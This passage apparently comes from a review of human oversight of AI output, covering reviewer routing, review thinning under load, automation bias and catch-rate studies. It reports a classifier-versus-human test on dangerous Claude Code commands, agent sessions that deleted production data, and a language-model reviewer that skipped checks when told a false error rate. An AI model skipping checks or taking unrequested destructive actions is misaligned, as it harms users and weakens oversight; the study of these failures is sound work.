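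Limits on reviewers' time change who should get which case. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of routine cases and 90% of complex ones, while Ben is right on 90% and 60%. There is one case of each kind, and each reviewer has time for only one. If Ana takes the routine case, where she is more accurate, the pair make 1.55 correct decisions on average. If she takes the complex one, they make 1.80. Ana is more accurate than Ben on both kinds, but her advantage is 5 percentage points on routine cases and 30 on complex ones, so she should take the complex case.

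Alves and colleagues built a system that makes this calculation for a whole team. One model estimates how likely the automatic answer is to be right. A second estimates the same for each reviewer on each case, and its training data needs only one person's decision per past case. An optimiser then assigns the cases to minimise the total expected cost of errors without exceeding any reviewer's limit. The organisation can set these limits on the day, so it need not retrain anything when someone is ill. Alves and colleagues also advise against training the automatic model to specialise in the cases it will keep, because it would then do badly on the rest if reviewers were unavailable.

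In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The analysts' mistakes varied with the features of each case, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate, but no real analysts took part. A real organisation would need cases with known correct answers to learn what each reviewer is good at, and few keep such records.

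*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates reviewers' expertise as they work, while keeping assignments within each reviewer's long-run capacity. It notes that earlier systems mostly learn expertise from past data. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with a language model that can pass questions to busy experts. It takes the current queue into account, so a question that should go to an expert when the queue is short may not be passed on when forty others are waiting. Such a system learns only from the questions it passes on, and only after the wait for an expert's answer, so it gets no correction on the answers it releases by itself, including confident errors.

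### When review lowers accuracy

Sending a case to a reviewer improves the result only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on the cases she receives. Nothing changes for the other cases, so:

**change in accuracy = share reviewed × (reviewer's accuracy − system's accuracy on the reviewed cases)**

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this with a system that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, warm enough to harm salmon. Their routing rule sent 44% of 1,208 test days to a simulated reviewer that gave wrong answers at random at a set rate.

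| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No review | 92.7% |
| Reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 91.3% |
| Reviewer who is right 95% of the time | 93.6% |

Reviewers improve the final decisions only if they are right more than 93.05% of the time, which is the system's own accuracy on the days it sent to review. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time makes those decisions worse and adds the expense of the review.

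The break-even is so high because the system was already right on most of the days the reviewer received. Yu and colleagues weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, so the rule sent her any day with even a 1% chance of a miss. Other routing rules set a much lower break-even. In the text-moderation test by Bachar and colleagues, 71% of the judgements that the learned router sent on were wrong, so any reviewer who was right on more than 29% of them would have improved accuracy. As a system improves, the break-even rises, and reviewers who once improved its output may start to make it worse.

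Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. In the river example, a false alarm costs 3 units and a review costs 1. The published figures imply that the system costs about 2.6 units a day without review. A reviewer who is right only 70% of the time lowers accuracy to 84.2%, but she catches enough of the expensive misses to cut the daily cost to about 1.6 units if the routing rule allows for her errors.

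But the system does better without this reviewer if it raises the alarm at a lower estimated probability, which reduces the cost to about 0.6. The original review rule has a cost of 0.57 with a perfect reviewer and about 0.8, interpolated from the published figures, with one who is right 95% of the time. These costs are illustrative, and a simpler confidence rule had a lower cost than either approach, at 0.42, though again with a perfect reviewer. Still, an organisation that wants to justify review should compare it with a more cautious automatic rule as well as with the current system.

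The simulated reviewer was equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard days. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on the hard cases that good routing sends them, so their average accuracy across all work would overstate how much they help. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewer accuracy from audited decisions. The audit should use the kind of cases that reach the reviewer.

### What happened when volume outran the reviewers

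Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that as the queue grows, even a diligent reviewer who wants to keep work moving will examine only the riskier drafts, and will spend less time on those. This is because each minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it.

The best field data come from software. A programmer submits each change to a product as a *pull request*, which a colleague traditionally reads before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times its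 earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Almost all the additional reviews therefore left no evidence that the reviewer had examined the change. This does not prove that people stopped looking, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number without human review grew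 about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the human reviews may never have caught much. Defects may also not have surfaced yet, since these measures miss security weaknesses and code that is hard to maintain. The study is therefore good evidence that human review gets thinner under load, but weak evidence about the harm this causes. The result offers little reassurance to a benefit office, because programmers can run automatic tests on code and there is no equivalent for a letter about someone's rent.

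Press reports in July 2026 repeated the figures for human and automated review from the study by He and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* attributes the figures to researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford who studied one mid-size company.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a much larger software company, so its evidence is self-reported. Since colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% had found it easier. Among respondents, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. One interviewee said that people who ask for a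 review "want an approval, they don't want a review". About 9% of the developers invited to take the survey answered, and those who struggled with reviews may have been more likely to reply.

The reviews had also become harder, which increases L as well as V. 60% of developers reported an increase in oversized changes, while 13% reported a decrease, and 49% said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. Reviewers used to save time by reading a trusted colleague's work lightly. One said he now has to check every change as if an intern had written it, because he cannot tell how much of it the colleague has read.

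*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes an earlier case at the American health insurer Cigna. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours.

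Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and, because it happens after treatment, does not deny anyone care. Patients filed a proposed class action in federal court in California in July 2023. At the software company, review became less thorough as volume grew, but Cigna appears to have built its process around sign-offs that took about a second. Whether or not such sign-offs satisfy the law, they could hardly have worked as a check on Cigna's software.

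### Hiring more reviewers or admitting fewer cases

Hiring works if the new reviewers can handle the cases that lack reviewers. In the invented team, two more generalists would raise total capacity by 20% but still leave the specialists with 6 minutes per case. Specialists take longer to find and train, and the people who could train them usually have the backlog. Hiring is most promising where the organisation controls its own volume and can hold back new AI output until the reviewers are in place. The software company instead set a target for output but none for review. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review.

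Another option is to limit how many cases are admitted for review. Naito proposes a cap on review time, such as 100 hours a week for a group of examiners. A case counts as finished only after a review at the required depth, and whatever the examiners cannot finish waits until the next week. The cap protects the time spent on each case but doesn't shorten the wait. If demand grows by 30% a year and admissions stay level, only 27% of demand is admitted after five years. Naito argues that overload already limits review by making it shallower, and that people can at least argue about a queue they can see.

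To control the queue, Naito would make submitters spend more of their own time on large or numerous submissions, judging them only by features that software can count. People adapt to such rules. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In simulations with assumed parameters, Naito's full design delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. In most runs, it loses that advantage if its effect on load fades within about six years.

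A limit on inflow suits an office's own AI system, which can stop drafting when the review queue is full. It is much less suitable for people applying for help. A claimant who waits three months for a careful decision may already have lost her home, so the office would have to weigh the harm from delay against the errors avoided.

Organisations can also reduce the time each review takes by requiring the author to do more before submitting a case. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues rated this among the most helpful changes, along with organisational support for review. In the interviews, several developers described authors who submitted AI-written code without reading it, which left all the checking to the reviewer.

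### Letting software check first

Using AI relieves an overloaded team only if it reduces the total human time per case, including the time spent repairing errors that escape review. Bartolucci and Vivo express the condition as:

**review time + chance that an error escapes × repair time < time to do the task by hand**

Suppose a letter takes 20 minutes to write by hand and an AI draft takes 6 minutes to review. If 10% of the drafts go out with an error that takes an hour to fix, each AI-drafted letter takes 12 minutes on average, and the team saves time. If 25% do, the average is 21 minutes, and the team would be better off without the AI. Even at the 10% error rate, if writing every letter by hand would take 120% of the team's capacity, the team has to draft more than 42% of them with AI to bring the load below capacity.

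Rare but long repairs can also lengthen waits, because each one holds up everything behind it. Suppose 5% of the letters come back, each takes 200 minutes to repair, and the time to write a letter by hand varies by around 10 minutes either way. The average time per letter falls from 20 minutes to 16, but in a team that was previously busy half the time, the average wait becomes about 3.6 times as long. In a team that was busy 95% of the time, the wait gets slightly shorter, because the time saved matters more when the team has almost none to spare.

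Software can also check the AI's output before a person does. Among the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed, 82% had used AI for reviewing. Of those asked about its effects, 78% thought it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it made them faster. Yet developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so the correlation does not show that the tools make the problem worse, but it is evidence that the tools alone do not solve it.

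Chohlas-Wood compares the language-model flags in the food-benefit simulation with a statistical risk model, another way of directing reviewers. The risk model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error but does not locate it, whereas a flag identifies a specific discrepancy, such as wages that differ from the payslip. In a plan that combines the two, reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

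The simulation covers 27 American jurisdictions with payment error rates of at least 6%, the level at which they must pay part of the benefits themselves from October 2027. The combined plan brings 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for the risk model alone and 19 for flags alone. Flags alone quickly bring California below the threshold but can't detect enough errors to do the same in Massachusetts. Where both the combined plan and the risk model alone succeed, the risk model alone typically takes about seven times as much reviewer time.

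That ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, whereas searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. The advantage of flags is partly built into these figures. Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time:

| Assumption | Cost of risk model alone, relative to combined plan |
|---|---|
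| Main assumptions | about 7 times |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 times |
| Searching one part of a case takes 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| Agency knows exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 times |
| Searches succeed 80% of the time | 2.8 times |

The combined plan is cheaper throughout, even when the agency knows which cases contain errors, because reviewers still have to find the error within each case. The costs exclude building the system and correcting the errors, and the simulation does not measure whether false flags would lead the agency to ask applicants for more documents.

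The combined plan is more vulnerable to reviewers who fail to correct flagged errors than to a model that fails to flag them. If the model misses every error in a case and raises no false flag, the case stays in the queue for an ordinary search. If the model flags an error and the reviewer wrongly dismisses it, nobody looks at the case again, so any unflagged errors survive too. When Chohlas-Wood lowered the model's detection rate from 80% to 60%, the plan brought 25 of the 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, compared with 24 when he instead lowered the reviewers' success rate by the same amount. The difference is small, but it comes from treating a case as finished once someone has dealt with its flags, a rule an agency could easily adopt without noticing. If reviewers instead follow the risk ranking throughout and also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions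 fall below 6%, though most need more reviewer time.

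## How often do reviewers catch the errors in front of them?

Chohlas-Wood's food-benefit simulation assumes that reviewers recognise and correct 80% of the real errors they check. When researchers have tested people on material with known errors, catch rates have mostly been lower, though they range from about 14% to more than 90%.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The lowest of these rates comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares two modes in a test of the company's own programming assistant. Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate automatic check) decides instead.

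Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The study also ran the classifier on the same commands.

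| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If they had blocked the same share of those 116 as they did of the other commands, they would have blocked about 17.

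Anthropic published these results a week before it began making auto mode the default on several paid plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. It doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this test, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The testers had little to lose because they were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, which probably lowered their catch rate. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the danger was visible in the command itself.

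Approving a command is also a different task from checking an answer. A permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else, whereas a reviewer in a benefit office is employed to check letters. But she may have to look up a rule before she can see that a letter is wrong. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the catch rate for letters or medical decisions, and it could be too low or too high.

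From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. It had a model grade each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

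Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems tended to flag sessions because the classifier had blocked something, the auto-mode group would include many sessions in which the harm never happened, which would lower its percentage. Anthropic found the gap at every severity level it tested, but these biases could affect all of them.

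### Why people miss errors they could see

In automation bias, a machine's suggestion pulls the reviewer away from the right answer, which she might have reached alone with the same evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this effect from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories, with a suggested category for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

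| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the image the whole time, so missing evidence cannot explain the fall. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but even the most experienced group was wrong on more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The AI product was fictitious, so these figures measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI. They may respond differently to a tool they have used for months.

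Attention can fade with time spent on a task, even without any suggestion from a machine, as it did for Bainbridge's plant operators. A reviewer should therefore catch more errors at the start of a shift than at the end, and more again after a break.

A fresh reviewer can still miss errors because errors are rare. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when there are few of them, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, cites work on this effect by Wolfe and colleagues from 2005. A reviewer who has found one error in the last 500 letters expects the next letter to be fine and may stop looking sooner than one who found an error ten minutes ago.

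Anthropic's study cannot separate fatigue from rarity. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has been working for some time, but she has also seen about fifty commands in a row with nothing obviously wrong, which teaches her to expect safe commands. Testers who click quickly may also reach fifty prompts more often than careful ones, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect a change in who was being tested. An experiment would have to vary both how often dangerous commands appear and when they appear to separate the effects of fatigue and rarity.

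These problems need different remedies. A break may restore a reviewer's attention, but errors will still be rare unless some are deliberately added to the work she reviews. Automation bias can be addressed by, for example, having her decide before she sees the AI's suggestion.

### When checking less makes sense

A reviewer who checks less as errors become rarer may be making a reasonable choice. Lijo's model shows why. Suppose that a share q of drafts contain an error, and that finding an error takes κ minutes on average if there is one. As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the first minutes of checking find the most. An error that escapes costs c minutes of somebody's time later, and an error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One more minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the saving c − R, comes to more than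 a minute. The reviewer should therefore stop when:

**chance that the draft still contains an error = κ ÷ (c − R)**

The right-hand side does not depend on how good the AI is. With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if it escapes, it comes to 0.85%. The reviewer checks each draft until the remaining risk falls to that level, and does not check at all if the risk starts below it. His formulas give:

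| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Drafts sent out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the catch rate falls from 92% to 15%, and the same share of letters goes out wrong. Without becoming careless, reviewers have used the entire improvement to save time. The letters become more accurate only once the AI is so good that reviewers stop checking.

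This is only reasonable if the reviewer counts the full harm of an escaped error. Suppose she counts only a tenth of it, 60 minutes instead of 600, because the claimant bears the rest. Her stopping point rises from 0.85% to 10%, so she has no reason of her own to check drafts that are wrong 2% of the time, although the full harm would justify about four minutes on each. Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they were in a similar position, and some may have judged correctly that a careful look was not worth their time.

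The reviewer also has to know the error rate. In Lijo's example, if 10% of drafts are wrong but she believes that 1% are, she spends 0.8 minutes on each instead of 12.3, and 8.5% go out wrong instead of 0.85%. This mistake wastes about 33 minutes per draft, counting the time needed to deal with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor, and so checking too much, wastes only about 7 minutes. An office that does not know how accurate its AI is should therefore check more than its best guess of the error rate would justify.

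Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. A language model checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each, and could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in almost every review it checked either all the lines or none. It checked nothing in three out of four reviews when the rate was 2%, and checked every line in all reviews when the rate was 10% or higher.

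In another part of the test, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewing model that the drafter's error rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when he gave the true rate. Warning the reviewing model to treat the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the only errors that got through were ones it had not checked.

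The test used one model, with the costs written into its instructions, so its results may not apply to people. A trial with consultants, which Lijo re-examines, found a similar pattern. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants were right, and they took 37.7 minutes on average. With GPT-4, 70.6% were right, in 30.9 minutes. Among those who also received an overview of how to prompt it, only 60.0% were right, in 26.2 minutes. The consultants who used GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or cared too little about an experimental task to check its answers. Lijo notes that it's impossible to tell which from the published data.

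### Doctors and teachers given wrong advice

Physicians have taken part in most of the recent trials. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw recommendations without errors, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

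The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Doctors' first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The reasoning scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted difference in those cases was about 28 points. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

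However, the comparison group had correct AI advice rather than no AI, so only part of the difference between the groups is harm from being misled. The rest is help that the misled group didn't get. The trial also included no untrained doctors, so it shows that doctors are still vulnerable after a 20-hour course, but not whether the course made them less vulnerable.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the level people reached without AI. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. These groups may also benefit most from good output. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the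 diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

None of these trials shows whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine or would defer just as much to a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. For about half of the teachers, the proposed mark was too harsh, because four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. For the rest, it was too generous, because only one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2.

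| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark said to be a colleague's | Mark said to be an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| No correction at all | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Harsh mark, after review | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Generous mark, after review | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left harsh marks further from the fair mark when they believed an AI had given them. The gap was 0.20 points larger in the raw data and 0.30 points larger after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The published figure of a 22% larger gap is based on the adjusted difference. For generous marks, the AI label made no statistically significant difference, but the results are also consistent with an effect of about half a point in either direction.

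The label effect is smaller than the general failure to correct. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had marked the work, and had a list that nearly gave them the answer, their final marks were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Much of what looks like deference to AI may therefore be deference to any number already written down. The researchers made the task easy so that it would isolate the effect of the label, and each teacher reviewed only one exercise, so the study did not test the effects of fatigue or how well teachers catch errors that are hard to find.

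It is less clear why teachers were more likely to let a harsh mark stand when it was labelled as AI-generated. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers accepting the harsh mark when they thought the grader was competent. But teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They gave these ratings after deciding on the mark. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that staff who are comfortable with technology make safer reviewers.

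### When reviewers lower the quality of good output

A reviewer who resists wrong advice may also resist correct advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, with cited sources, and could change their own. CORA is a system that searches medical texts before a language model replies. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

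The published counts allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right:

| | Decisions | Physician right before advice | Physician right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

The benefit of CORA's answers in the first row far outweighed the harm in the second, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. But it was right in 87.5% of the decisions, while the physicians who had seen its answers were right in only 82.6%. Compared with accepting every answer, the physicians avoided 31 errors and introduced 67, mostly by keeping their own wrong answer when CORA's was right. The less accurate reviewer in the river-temperature example had the same effect. The physicians were answering examination-style questions, not approving letters, and in a clinic they would also have the patient in front of them.

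*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found the same pattern in office work. In a preregistered trial at Yale, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Models were assigned at random. Experienced professionals graded the results on a scale up to 7, and a grade of 5 or more raised the participant's pay from $15 to $30.

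On analytical and writing tasks, people working alone averaged a grade of 3.52 and people using a model averaged 4.34. Merali also graded answers that the models produced without a person, and these improved by about half a grade for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. The grades of people using the models did not improve as training computing power increased. People with weak models, whose own answers scored about 3.3 to 3.7, raised them to around 4.3. People with the strongest models also ended up at around 4.3, although those models' own answers scored about 5 to 6.

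The trial doesn't quite show that participants actively degraded the better output, as Merali concludes, because nobody gave them a finished draft to review. They used a chatbot to do a task, and the answers graded 5 or 6 came from separate runs. Some participants may have asked the model for help with only part of the work, or left out information that would have produced a better answer, and so never saw the better output. Merali also suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop there. That fits poorly with the bonus, since the average grade stayed below the one needed to earn it.

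Even so, the result should concern any organisation that has reviewers rewrite drafts freely. The number of edits is not a reliable sign that review works, because the same number may improve weak drafts but make strong ones worse. Asking reviewers at the approval step to name the error before changing anything would at least separate corrections from changes of taste.

### What the successful reviewers had

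Review sometimes works on real cases as well as in experiments, as overrides by child-welfare staff in Allegheny County show. Staff screening child-welfare reports can compare a risk score with the allegation itself, so they can have reasons to doubt the score that don't come from the algorithm. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had only the command and what they already knew about commands.

The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues could also compare the advice with something, in their case an answer they had already given. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). That is far better than the radiologists did with wrong suggestions, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Nobody in the study saw CORA's answer first, so the study didn't test how much of the physicians'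 resistance came from having committed to an answer.

Checking the sources made a much larger difference within the study. When physicians judged that none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one did, they kept their right answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the direction of cause is uncertain, because a physician already persuaded by the answer might have read the citation more generously. Still, people who looked for support and found none were among the most reliable reviewers in any of these experiments.

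Doctors also did better when given a hint about which advice to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

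The trial tested the general figure and the case-by-case rating together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Lijo's model suggests that the rating matters more when a system is mostly reliable, because a low average error rate is a reason to check less, and reviewers then need the rating to identify which cases to check more closely. The rating has the same weakness as the routing signals in the earlier sections, because it will show a green light for a wrong answer if all the models make the same error.

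In all these medical trials, errors were far more common than an organisation would normally tolerate. The deliberate errors affected half of the cases in both trials with AI-trained physicians and 30% of the later mammograms. Doctors who see a wrong recommendation in half of their cases have good reason to stay alert. If they miss more errors when errors are rare, as people do in search tasks, they will catch a smaller share in ordinary work than in the trials. Real consequences for patients could raise that share, but none of these trials measured either effect.

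Reviewers' willingness to object also depends on what they are reviewing. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its single commands, although a rejected plan is not necessarily wrong.

An independent view helps only if it is usually right. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had 228 physicians choose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers chose these cases because their AI model did poorly on them. Without AI advice, the physicians chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions, or 47.1%. If a hospital sends reviewers its hardest cases because the AI is unreliable on them, the reviewers may often be wrong too.

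## What does a reviewer need to see?

If a draft says that a household earned £1,640 in May, a reviewer can compare the figure with the payslip in a few seconds. If an AI system condenses a 200-page case file into one page, she can't be sure that nothing important is missing unless she reads the file, and that check can take as long as writing the summary by hand. How much a better screen can help depends on which kind of output she is reviewing.

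### Can anyone check a summary without redoing it?

Relins and Birks (2026), in their policing preprint *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that reviewing the second kind of output conflicts with saving time. An older risk tool gives an officer a score, and she adds context that the tool lacks, without having to check its workings. A language model that summarises evidence does the officer's own analysis for her. To find an error in the summary, she must either already know the correct analysis, in which case she did not need the summary, or work it out herself, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks add that a summary can mislead even if every sentence is true, because it can leave out evidence or give some of it too much weight.

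Britain's Home Office has piloted a tool that summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews. In small pilots in 2024, it saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN, an immigration-law news service. The department reported no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, though pilots this small could easily miss a rare but serious omission. The tool saved time because officials spent less of it on the transcripts, so an official who read each transcript in full to check its summary would lose much of that saving.

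The argument is convincing about complete checks, but a reviewer can also do a partial check. Suppose a summary makes 20 factual claims about a file that takes three hours to read. If each claim links to its page and takes 90 seconds to check, the reviewer can check them all in 30 minutes. She would find any claims that the file contradicts, but she wouldn't find a witness the summary left out, because there would be no claim to check. Passing a partial check can also be misleading. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed automatic tests was often unfit for use.

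Checkable intermediate steps could expose some omissions. The system could first list every date, injury and named person in the file, with page numbers, and then write the summary from that list. The reviewer could scan the list for items that the summary does not mention, though she would still miss anything left off the list. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar idea for data analysis, using citations that link a claim to the analytic steps and results behind it. In a crowdsourced experiment, participants tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate with these citations than with program code or no explanation, but they did not have to decide whether to release the claims.

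Reviewers can also estimate how often summaries go wrong by checking a random sample. If officials reread the full transcript for one asylum summary in ten, they would lose only about a tenth of the time the summaries save, or 2.3 minutes per case on average.

Relins and Birks are therefore right that nobody can rule out omissions without redoing most of the work. But an office can still save some of that work if it decides which errors it is willing to miss.

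### Source passages and explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers each about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, and another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer. The third group could open an explanation by a language model, which the instructions described as a different AI's check of the answer.

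| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

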